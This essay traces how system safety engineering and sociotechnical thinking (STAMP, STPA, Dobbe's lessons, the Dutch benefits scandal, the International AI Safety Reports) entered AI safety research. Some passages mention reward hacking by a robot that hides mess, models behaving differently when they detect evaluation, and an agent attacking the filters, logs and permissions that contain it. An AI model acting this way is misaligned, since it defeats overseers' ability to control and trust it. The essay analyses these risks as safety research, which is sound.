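# How system safety and sociotechnical thinking entered AI safety research

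## System safety and the AI research it met

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies, removes and controls hazards throughout a system's life, from design to daily operation. It grew out of American missile and aircraft programmes after the Second World War. Its best-known theorist is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is much younger and took little from system safety until around 2020. Since then, researchers concerned with human extinction, researchers concerned with discrimination and other social harms, and people who design tests for AI models have all borrowed from it, and Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has drawn seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work.

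AI safety researchers borrowed ideas that address a problem engineers faced well before modern AI. The usual theory of accidents stopped working once machines ran on software.

### From broken parts to inadequate control

Engineers long explained an accident as a chain of events that begins with something breaking. For example, moisture corrodes a steel tank, the weakened metal bursts under operating pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. With this model, engineers can identify safeguards, such as thicker walls or a barrier around the tank, and can estimate an accident's probability. Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). The analyst works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of component failures that could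 cause it, then combines their probabilities. The older Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the failure of each part to its effects.

The arithmetic holds only if the parts behave independently, act in the assembled system as they do on the test bench, do not influence one another through feedback loops, and interact simply enough for an analyst to examine them in pairs. Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept in the *STPA Handbook* that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for electromechanical machines, but they are not close enough for machines full of software.

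Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just been added, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component, including the program, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the release. Duplicating components can even add problems. On a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, every software problem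 in flight testing came from the extra code that managed the duplication.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already named such events system accidents. Leveson says they are becoming more common because of what she calls the curse of flexibility. Physical limits keep designs that use gears and relays fairly simple, but programmers face no such limits and can easily write something that nobody fully understands. Software also doesn't wear out. When it does harm, it usually does what its developers intended, in circumstances they had not thought through. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, which state what the software should do.

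Nancy Leveson developed STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, to replace the older explanation of accidents as the result of broken parts. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces the limits a system must stay within. A broken part can cause this, so STAMP keeps the older explanation as a special case. It also covers accidents caused by wrong requirements, sound subsystems that interfere with each other, and managers who never hear about a near miss.

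The exact meanings of the theory's terms matter because AI researchers later stretched several of them. A *loss* is any outcome that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. Deaths and injuries count, and pollution, a failed mission or leaked data may count too. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power station, the hazard is a release of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths that may follow. Engineers can control whether the plant releases the material, but whether a release kills anyone depends partly on how close the nearest town is and on the wind, which they cannot control. A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system must always meet to prevent a hazard, in this case that the plant must not release radioactive material.

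A hierarchy of controllers, called the *control structure*, enforces the constraints. A controller may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Controllers send commands and instructions (*control actions*) down the hierarchy and receive *feedback* about the state of whatever they control. Every controller also has a *process model*, its internal picture of the thing it controls, which is a set of beliefs in a person and may be a few variables in software. Many accidents begin when the process model stops matching reality.

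The handbook illustrates missing feedback with a flight simulator at the University of Graz, whose rudder pedals kept breaking although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Strengthening the pedals or lecturing the pilots would have hidden the problem.

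STAMP defines control broadly enough to include interlocks, backup valves, maintenance procedures, insurance, courts and company culture. This breadth helps explain why the theory appealed to people who study AI companies as well as AI models. But it also means that an investigator can find some control that fell short after any accident, so STAMP by itself rules out very little. Its value depends on whether the methods built on it find dangers that other methods miss.

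### STPA on the doors of a train

The main method for finding dangers in advance is STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four steps, which Thomas illustrates with a simple example, an automatic controller for train doors.

**Step one: define the purpose.** The analyst lists losses, then hazards, then constraints. The losses here are that someone falls out of the train, that a closing door hits someone, or that people cannot get out in an emergency. Three hazards could lead to them:

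- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open when the train is away from a station or out of line with the platform.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot leave during an emergency.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, for instance that the doors must never close on a person in the doorway.

The second step is to model the control structure. The controller can start or stop the opening of the doors, and start or stop their closing. The hazards determine what its process model must contain: whether the train is moving, whether it is in line with a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether the doorway is clear. Sensors must supply this information as feedback. A fuller model would put the driver, the railway company and the regulator above the controller, each with their own commands and feedback. The diagram shows who can instruct whom, but the recipients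 may not obey.

**Step three: identify unsafe control actions.** A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways, and the analyst tries each of them on each command. For the doors, Thomas obtains the following:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Command to open | Command to close |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No command during an emergency evacuation (H-3) | No command before the train sets off (H-2) |
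| Given in the wrong situation | Train is moving, or out of line with the platform (H-2) | Someone is in the doorway (H-1), or passengers are evacuating (H-3) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Before the train has stopped (H-2), or late in an emergency (H-3) | Before passengers have finished boarding (H-1), or after the train has started (H-2) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Doors stop opening partway in an emergency (H-3) | Doors stop short of fully closed (H-2) |

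The analysis deliberately omits doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop. This would infuriate passengers, but it leads to none of the three hazards, so it does not count as unsafe. It would count if the stakeholders had listed inconvenience among the losses. The people who draw up that list in step one decide which harms matter in the analysis.

Thomas also gave this step a mathematical form. An unsafe control action is a tuple $(S, T, CA, C)$: a controller $S$, a type $T$ (provided or not provided), a control action $CA$, and a context $C$ that fixes the value of every relevant variable. With three two-valued variables (moving or stopped, emergency or none, in line with the platform or not) the open command has eight possible contexts, and an engineer can check them all. Let $HP(H,S,CA,C)$ be true when giving the command in that context causes hazard $H$, and $HNP(H,S,CA,C)$ when withholding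 it does. Let $R(S,CA,C)$ be true when the specification requires the command. A safe specification then has to satisfy, for every hazard, controller, command and context,

$$HP(H,S,CA,C) \Rightarrow \neg R(S,CA,C), \qquad HNP(H,S,CA,C) \Rightarrow R(S,CA,C).$$

If giving a command causes one hazard and withholding it in the same context causes another, no specification can satisfy both conditions, and the fault lies in the design of the wider system. A fire on a moving train could create this conflict, because passengers may fall out if the doors open but are trapped with the fire if they stay closed. Thomas suggests letting passengers walk through to the next carriage, which changes the train rather than the software.

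In step four, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to the unsafe actions. Suppose the controller commands the doors to close while someone stands in the doorway. Its process model may show the doorway as clear because a sensor has failed, because the signal arrived late or corrupted, or because the designers never provided a signal. Only the failed sensor is a broken part. The analyst also looks for cases in which the controller issues the right command but the doors do not carry it out.

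Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. That may well be true of the categories, but there is no proof that an analyst has chosen all the relevant variables. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis that applies STPA to plans for semi-automated operation of Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, identifies a case where the system fails to detect a passenger between the train doors and the platform doors at departure. An analysis with a variable only for the doorway would miss this case.

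The evidence that STPA outperforms older methods comes largely from its own advocates. The handbook reports that in many comparisons with fault trees and similar techniques, STPA always found every scenario the others found and many more, at lower cost. It supports this with a set of workshop presentations. Eight years later Leveson made a much more modest claim, describing scientific evaluations and comparisons as "beginning". STPA is designed to find accidents that happen without component failures and FMEA is not, so it is unsurprising that STPA finds them. It is harder to establish whether the finished systems are safer. Aviation's excellent record, which Leveson often cites, doesn't settle this, because much of the improvement came before STAMP existed and is therefore mainly evidence for the older practice of system safety.

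### Safety-II and high-reliability organisations

Two other schools of safety research also look beyond the failure of individual components and are easy to confuse with Leveson's. In *Safety-III*, Leveson carefully distinguishes her approach from both.

Erik Hollnagel's Safety-II defines safety as a condition in which as many things as possible go right, and he wants investigators to study ordinary, successful work. Leveson replies that a chemical plant can meet its daily quota and pollute more at the same time, so more things going right does not have to mean fewer going wrong. Success can also mislead, since hospitals had used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a change in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose. Leveson's argument is less fair where she reads "goes right" as "no accident occurs" and then shows that this turns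 Hollnagel's sentences into truisms. Hollnagel is interested in how people adjust their work to circumstances, and Leveson agrees that they must be able to. She disagrees mainly about what makes this possible, arguing that people can rescue a situation only if designers have given them timely information and some means to act on it. The operators at Fukushima were highly trained, but the electrical equipment they needed was in a basement that the tsunami flooded immediately.

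Research on high-reliability organisations examines the habits shared by organisations that have few accidents given the danger of their work. It began with places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Leveson argues that this literature confuses safety with reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification requires. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but it is more dangerous in the shopping centre. She adds that organisations devoted to high-reliability principles were involved in some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years, including the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. This evidence is much weaker than her conceptual point, because two disasters cannot show that the principles fail in general and she gives no accident rates for the organisations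 that follow them.

### Where "sociotechnical" came from

A sociotechnical system is one whose behaviour arises from technology, people and institutions acting together. The term predates STAMP. Eric Trist and colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London developed it from studies of British coal mines after the Second World War. In 1951 Trist and Kenneth Bamforth, a former miner, reported that mechanised mining had broken up small teams that handled the whole job and given each shift a single task. The new machinery brought absenteeism and disappointing output. Later Tavistock studies found pits that used similar equipment but organised the work differently and did better. The researchers concluded that engineers and managers should design the machinery and the organisation of work together.

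Leveson also uses the word "sociotechnical", but notes that sociologists often take it to mean attention to the social and organisational side of a system. Her own approach covers the physical side as well and rests on systems theory, the general study of complex wholes that began with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and others in the 1920s. The word entered AI research largely through sociology. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argued that computer scientists who tried to make an algorithm fair were drawing the boundary of the system too tightly around the algorithm, leaving out the judges, officials or employers who act on its output. An engineer trained in STPA would recognise this criticism, but the paper came out of law and the social study of technology.

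### Machine-learning safety before the borrowing

The best starting point for the technical side of AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to move the discussion away from speculation about superintelligent machines and towards problems that machine-learning researchers could study experimentally. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot.

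If the designers write down the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because doing so is quicker (a negative side effect), or it may earn its reward for a tidy office by covering up the mess (reward hacking). If the right objective is impractical to check often, the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking the staff every time, a problem the paper calls scalable oversight. Learning can go wrong even with a correct objective. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or bring habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (a failure of robustness to distributional shift).

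The remedies that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes for side effects adjust what the robot optimises or how it learns. One is to penalise the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the office and its initial state, but the paper notes that such a robot would resist every change, including changes that other people make. Another is to compare the office with how it would look had the robot done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot in the middle of carrying a heavy box. None of the remedies involves the person who supervises the robot, the manager who decides which rooms it may enter or the firm that sold it.

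"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) still has much in common with Leveson's work. A robot that perfectly pursues a badly written objective is close to a program that perfectly meets a bad requirement, and neither contains a broken part. But Amodei and colleagues measure harm against the designer's intention, so they would not count it as an accident if a face-recognition system did exactly what its buyer ordered and led the police to the wrong people. Leveson would count it as a loss if those people were among the stakeholders. The 2016 paper strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, security and policy, but treated it as a separate class of problem.

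That separation also existed between groups of people. One community worked on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its main reference points were the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and, increasingly, the safety teams of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of its money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

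The other community studied harms that AI systems were already causing, especially to people with little power over them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* (2018) that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This community gathered at the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency now called FAccT, and at organisations such as the AI Now Institute in New York. It drew on law, sociology and the study of race and gender as much as on computer science.

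Relations between the two communities were often poor. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter focused on a hypothetical future and ignored the companies responsible for present harm. But the communities were never fully separate. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in 2020 that the usual contrast between near-term and long-term concerns combines several separate questions, such as how capable the systems are, how certain the harm is and how extreme it would be, and that researchers can combine the answers in many ways. Both communities worked on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), robustness and auditing. Some people belonged to both.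 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, has written on whose values an AI system should follow and on the social harms of language models.

Meanwhile, safety engineers had begun applying STPA to machine learning themselves. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found 31 such papers published since 2015, most often about self-driving vehicles, but also about ships, drones and robots that work beside people. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extended the method to software that reconfigures itself while it runs, because earlier analyses had overlooked the part of the program that selects the changes. Most of this work treated the trained model as one more component in a vehicle or machine. Qi and colleagues classified only two of the 31 papers as modelling the development process,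 although machine-learning failures often originate there, in data collection and training.

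## Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe trained in control engineering at Delft and Berkeley and then joined the AI Now Institute. There he and Inioluwa Deborah Raji wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short reply to the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The reply circulated as a workshop paper from 2020. Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems from the 2016 paper, found real cases of each, and asked what the technical description left out.

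They chose self-driving cars as the example for safe exploration, because the makers gather training data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver looked at a phone. Someone thinking in terms of the 2016 paper might conclude that the car needed a fallback for an inattentive driver. Uber already had some oversight, because managers could review how the drivers behaved, but they rarely did. In the second case, from 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. He could have overridden the system at any time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's method of checking his attention through the steering wheel did not work.

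In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) reports that the NTSB put the driver's conduct first and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe slightly oversimplify this finding by giving the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Even so, both companies had a safety mechanism that worked in theory but that people did not use as the designers assumed.

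The second problem was negative side effects. In the 2016 paper, the robot breaks a vase because nobody thought to tell it to avoid vases. Netflix, by contrast, exposed subscribers' viewing records in a public contest to improve its recommendations, so it gained from the same act that harmed them. The subscribers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down otherwise. They also point to harms that occur before a model does anything, such as collecting millions of faces without consent or paying people poorly to label disturbing images. Penalizing the robot for its effects on its surroundings cannot prevent these harms, because they occur before the robot exists.

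Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it drew on treatment guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The centre closed the project before any doctor had trusted Watson with a patient.

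Raji and Dobbe chose these few cases to make a point, so the cases cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes. The technical faults mattered too, since the Tesla could not recognise a lorry across its path. But the cases do show that the 2016 categories, which sort accidents by where the technical design went wrong, miss causes that investigators consider important. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) similarly criticised proposals that reduce safety to technical design, operating conditions or the user's experience. Dobbe turned to Leveson for a broader method.

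### Seven lessons

Dobbe's 2022 chapter takes its seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*.

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, so developers should look for hazards in the system around the model. Suppose a developer removes a measurable bias from a program that predicts crime. Officers still decide whom to arrest, and if they make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests become training data for the next version. An analyst finds this loop only by drawing the boundary of the system around the police as well as the program.
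2. Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, and a chain of events describes them badly. Dobbe wants designers to write constraints and decide who enforces each one. After the Tesla crash, one might be that the car must not let a driver disengage for long, and another that Autopilot must not operate where errors in its vision system could cause a crash.
3. Probability may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk. Training makes bad outputs rarer without ruling any of them out, and it folds many different dangers into one score without naming them. Designers should spell out the conditions for safe operation in a process model.
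4. Operators' errors come from the environment they work in. Designers, operators and the people affected each have a mental model of the system, and these drift apart as operators adapt to time pressure and local conditions. Someone has to keep realigning them. Designers can also give operators more than one route to a safe state, let them act in small steps, and make mistakes visible while there is still time to reverse them. A law that merely demands human oversight provides none of this, and can leave a front-line worker taking the blame for a system they barely control.
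5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe, because its requirements may be wrong. Dobbe thinks large language models are so flexible that developers struggle to impose reasonable requirements on them at all. He would extend hazard analysis to suppliers and cloud platforms, because a public agency that rents its software may be unable to build in a safety requirement.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found this drift predictable enough to manage. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, with audits that cover every level of the control structure and do not punish people for what they reveal.
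7. Blame is the enemy of safety, so organisations need a culture in which people can report problems without fear.

The first and fifth lessons overlap heavily. The third is the most open to dispute. A process model specifies what must hold but doesn't guarantee that it will, and an engineer who has written "the doorway must be clear" still needs to know how often the doorway sensor fails. Dobbe himself warns that it would be naive to expect these strategies to transfer easily, because the flexibility of AI makes it hard to write a good process model.

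### Four conditions and the Dutch benefits scandal

Dobbe uses "process model" more broadly than Leveson does, to mean a description of the whole control task and not only the controller's internal picture. This description sets four conditions that a controller must meet, whether it is a program, an official, or both.

- **Goal:** the controller has objectives to pursue and safety constraints to enforce.
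- **Action:** it can change the state of the process.
- **Observability:** it can find out what state the process is in.
- **Model:** it has an adequate picture of how the process works. A person who works with an AI system also needs an adequate picture of the AI.

Dobbe applies these four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes or cars, and there were forced divorces and suicides. The tax administration had used a risk classification system that, in Dobbe's account, discriminated by ethnicity and income. He finds that officials made decisions (action) based on illegitimate inputs (observability), without knowing what those decisions did to families (model) and without safeguards against harm (goal).

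*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applies STPA to the tax administration's core processes. Several divisions entered and changed risk signals in one central database, each under its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered or altered a signal, which is a failure of observability.

The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Caseworkers manually checked any new signal about someone on the list. Until 2019 the administration also used the list to train and test its risk models. Suspicion therefore led to more checks, which made a finding of fraud more likely, and the models learned from a record of whom officials already suspected. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Nobody had adequate control over the list, so the action condition failed along with the model condition.

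The third mechanism was a tick-box labelled "1x1". Caseworkers used it to mark people who needed further assessment, including some who had unknowingly filed a faulty return. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and believed a tick meant proven fraud, so they denied these people a personal payment plan.

The four conditions account well for the problem with the tick-box, since even an official who cared only about recovering money would want colleagues to know what the box meant. The goal condition is less helpful in explaining the harm to families, because the tax administration did have a goal, which was to catch fraud. Dobbe's analysis counts that harm because he includes the families' finances and health in the process and treats their protection as a constraint. If an analyst had listed only undetected fraud as a loss, the system could have met all four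 conditions and ruined some of the same families more efficiently. As with the train doors, the analyst has to choose which losses count before applying the method, because the method provides no way to choose them.

Hindsight also weakens Dobbe's claim that analysts would "naturally" have identified the hazards had they included the human side. Enbergs and colleagues drew on an investigation published by the accountancy firm PwC in 2021, so they were sorting failures that others had already found. A second Dutch study, of a major city's welfare-fraud model, comes closer to a real test, although the city had already stopped using the model. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, researchers identified five types of hazard that could have followed the model's introduction and considered how explanations of its decisions might help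 with each.

### Accurate face recognition and imperfect forecasts

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives AI examples for both halves of the first lesson, that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition has become steadily more accurate, and a government that wants to persecute a minority can use it to do so more reliably. Aviation stays safe even though it uses AI weather models that are sometimes wrong. A bad forecast costs money but rarely endangers anyone, because crews can update it with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

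The face-recognition example depends on somebody meaning harm, so it is less informative than the reactor accident in England, where everyone meant well. The forecasting example supports tolerating only one unreliable component at a time. Airlines can tolerate a poor forecast because the instruments and the pilots are good, so a designer who relaxes the demands on the AI has to be strict about other parts of the system.

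### What public officials notice

Dobbe and colleagues at Delft also asked whether people who work with machine learning in government already think in terms of system safety. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch professionals from ten organisations. Half worked at agencies that use machine learning and half at agencies that supervise its use. The interviewers asked broad questions about risks and how to reduce them, without explaining system safety. They then coded the transcripts, starting from a list of codes based on Leveson's concepts, and ended with 51 codes attached to 328 passages.

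The interviewees' concerns fell into five groups: complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and the complexity of the systems themselves. One citizen kept receiving wrong decisions until officials brought everyone together and discovered that the agency receiving the data interpreted it differently from the agency that issued it. One interviewee knew of a model in use despite very low accuracy. The same person said that with checklists "people stop thinking" about safety.

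Delfos and colleagues also looked for ideas from system safety that nobody had raised, and found four:

- explicit safety goals and constraints;
- designs that deal with causes outside the software, such as the practices that put bias into the data;
- a worked-out control structure;
- the drift towards higher risk.

The control structure has obvious gaps. Parliament made the Dutch data protection authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" but did not extend its legal mandate beyond data protection. Some interviewees described citizens as controllers who could keep the government in check, but Delfos and colleagues argue that citizens do not meet the conditions for control because they cannot see the risks, do not understand how the systems work and have few means of intervening.

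The study is a useful description but a weak test of its hypothesis that systems theory describes machine-learning systems best. The coding began with that theory's own concepts, and when interviewees did not mention one of them, Delfos and colleagues counted this as a gap in the interviewees' thinking, never as a point against the theory. It is hard to see what answer could have counted against it. They concede that their reasoning cannot show systems theory to be the best lens. The interviewees' failure to mention constraints or drift is also weak evidence of a gap, because nobody asked about them. Still, the resulting advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow. TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer*, written for a general audience, advises an agency to decide in advance which accidents it wants to prevent.

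### Who decides what counts as a loss

Leveson lets stakeholders define the losses, and Dobbe's main addition is to ask who gets to be a stakeholder. He and Raji had already called for ways for affected communities to dissent from a design. In the 2022 chapter he warns that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", because someone has to draw the system's boundary and write the model. He wants vulnerable people to take part in those decisions, much as patients' safety became the central concern of good hospitals.

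Dobbe also broadens what system safety should protect. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, apply a system safety perspective to the rule of law, and Dobbe's 2025 brief adds fairness, privacy, access and justice. He also treats the power of large technology companies as a safety concern, because a state that depends on their infrastructure may lose the ability to understand or regulate what it uses.

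All of this fits Leveson's definitions, since a wrongful accusation of fraud surely counts as a loss, but rights are hard to treat as safety constraints. A safety constraint must always hold, and rights often conflict. One official in the Delfos study pointed out that nobody can test an algorithm for sexism without data on gender, which a strict privacy rule might forbid. As with a fire on a moving train, an engineer would redesign the wider system, perhaps by letting an independent auditor hold the data. Redesign can resolve some conflicts, but a disagreement about how much fraud a state should tolerate to spare innocent families needs a political decision. Dobbe's insistence on who takes part is more useful there than any formal method.

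### The International AI Safety Report

Dobbe wrote his 2025 brief in response to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). After the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, 96 experts prepared the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel whose members were nominated by thirty countries. Raji was one of the writers. In the chapter on managing risk, Bengio recommends system safety as a helpful approach and explains that accidents can have more complicated causes than failed components. He also acknowledges that evaluators currently look largely at the model and neglect its users and uses.

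The borrowing was incomplete. The same chapter describes safety analysis as a way to anticipate how component failures lead to system-level hazards, which is the older theory Leveson set out to replace. It also defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, whereas Leveson defines it as a system state that engineers can control.

Dobbe published his objections about a week later. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models plus parts such as an interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and he thinks this confuses safety with model reliability. He also objects to the phrase "unintended harm" for cases where users mean no harm but the AI malfunctions. He argues that developers can foresee many such malfunctions, so the users' intentions are irrelevant. He also complains that system safety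 is missing from the executive summary and recommendations. He is right about the summary, but the report makes no policy recommendations.

A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described system safety more accurately but gave it less prominence. It says that hazards can emerge from interactions between subsystems, people and surroundings as well as from failures, and it names STPA. One of the core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had worked with Dobbe on hazard analysis, and Dobbe was an informal reviewer. But system safety now takes up one row in a table of example methods and is no longer among the key points on risk management. The report gives more prominence to defence in depth, which means stacking independent safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The new edition also concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities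 and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, several of which matter most to Dobbe.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), another international document, gives the subject more room. It has a whole subsection on system safety assessment, which includes the effects of AI on social and political structures. But it describes the aim as checking that a critical system keeps working as intended despite human error, insider threats or failed components. That aim would miss cases like the English reactor, where the computer worked as intended throughout. The document also acknowledges that few organisations in AI carry out system safety audits.

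### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe's brief concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, so a claim that some software is safe means nothing without a context.
2. Engineers must therefore set safety requirements for the system in use and derive the requirements on each component from those.
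3. A company that builds a general-purpose model leaves the uses open, and other firms build products on it. The people who make the model are far from the people who understand those uses.
4. Nobody fully understands how large models work inside, or what they should and should not do. They are the extreme case of Leveson's curse of flexibility.
5. Developers try to repair this afterwards with further training and filters, which may make the model more reliable but cannot rule out unsafe outputs.

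Two conclusions are tangled together here. The weaker one is that nobody can call a model safe in isolation. The stronger one is that nobody can make a general-purpose system safe. Some notation helps to separate them. Let $S(m,k,c)$ mean that model $m$, surrounded by controls $k$ such as filters, permissions and human supervisors, meets every safety constraint in context $c$. The weaker claim is that $S$ needs all three terms, so "model $m$ is safe" is an unfinished sentence. The stronger claim is

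$$\forall k\ \exists c \in C:\ \neg S(m,k,c),$$

where $C$ contains every context in which people will use the system. In words, whatever controls anyone adds, some use remains unsafe.

The first premise is enough to support the weaker claim, and I see no good reply to it. But it also counts against the stronger claim, because if safety is a property of the whole system, a safe system can contain a poor component, as aviation does with weather forecasts. Dobbe allows for this when he suggests that designers might find acceptable ways to work with unsafe outputs.

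The stronger claim also requires the premise that, across the whole range of uses, no controls outside the model can compensate for what nobody understands inside it. The fourth and fifth premises make this plausible but don't establish it. Dobbe cites Bengio's 2025 finding that no method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. That finding concerns models and the techniques applied to them, so it doesn't follow that permissions, procedures and trained staff must fail too.

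A designer can also shrink $C$. A hospital might let a model draft letters for a doctor to check and sign, and block everything else. That could well be safe, but the system is hardly general-purpose any more, and if every safe system has to be narrowed like this, "safe general-purpose system" is an oxymoron almost by definition. Dobbe is more careful in the text than in the heading. Asked whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes", and he recommends simpler models in many safety-critical settings. That is reasonable engineering advice, but it is much weaker than the claim in the heading.

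Both claims look different for an autonomous agent, an AI system that plans and acts with little supervision. An agent that could break into almost any computer system would have that ability whether a bank, a school or a power company used it. A tester could therefore call it dangerous without asking who will use it. This doesn't quite refute the weaker claim, because the tester means that the agent is dangerous in nearly every realistic context. On a sealed computer with no network, the same agent could not break into anything outside that computer.

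Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently from how they would in real use, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Even so, testers can measure much of the danger before anyone has chosen a use, so AI companies that tie their safeguards to a model's capabilities have a sound reason to do so. Studying each workplace would therefore add less here than it did for welfare fraud.

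The stronger claim is more plausible for this agent, though for a reason that Dobbe does not give. His remedies assume that the surroundings stay fixed while designers build constraints into them. An agent that can break into computers can also attack the filters, logs and permissions that make up $k$. If it is capable enough and inclined to do so, software controls will not contain it, and the missing premise becomes much easier to believe. Generality has little to do with this, because a narrow program that only broke into computers could defeat the same controls. Whether the controls work depends on the agent's capabilities and inclinations, and its inclinations depend partly on the model itself, which Dobbe thinks AI safety researchers already focus on too much.

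## Risk and reliability in research on existential risk

Researchers concerned with existential risk had long studied what a very capable AI system would be inclined to do. They respected safety engineering but mostly left it to others. In October 2013 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy spoke with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant argues that people who build safety-critical systems choose designs that let them guarantee limits on the system's behaviour. The same participant thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which would offer no such guarantees.

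Two years later MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, by its director Nate Soares, explained why the institute worked on alignment instead. Soares compared building advanced AI to flying to the Moon. Safety engineers make sure the rocket's materials survive the launch and the crew can escape if something fails. Alignment researchers work out how to reach the Moon at all, which requires calculus and celestial mechanics. Soares thought AI was still at the stage of asking how fast to fire a cannonball to put it into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. He called safety engineering indispensable but thought it inseparable from making AI more capable. He therefore expected developers to do it anyway, while few people worked on alignment.

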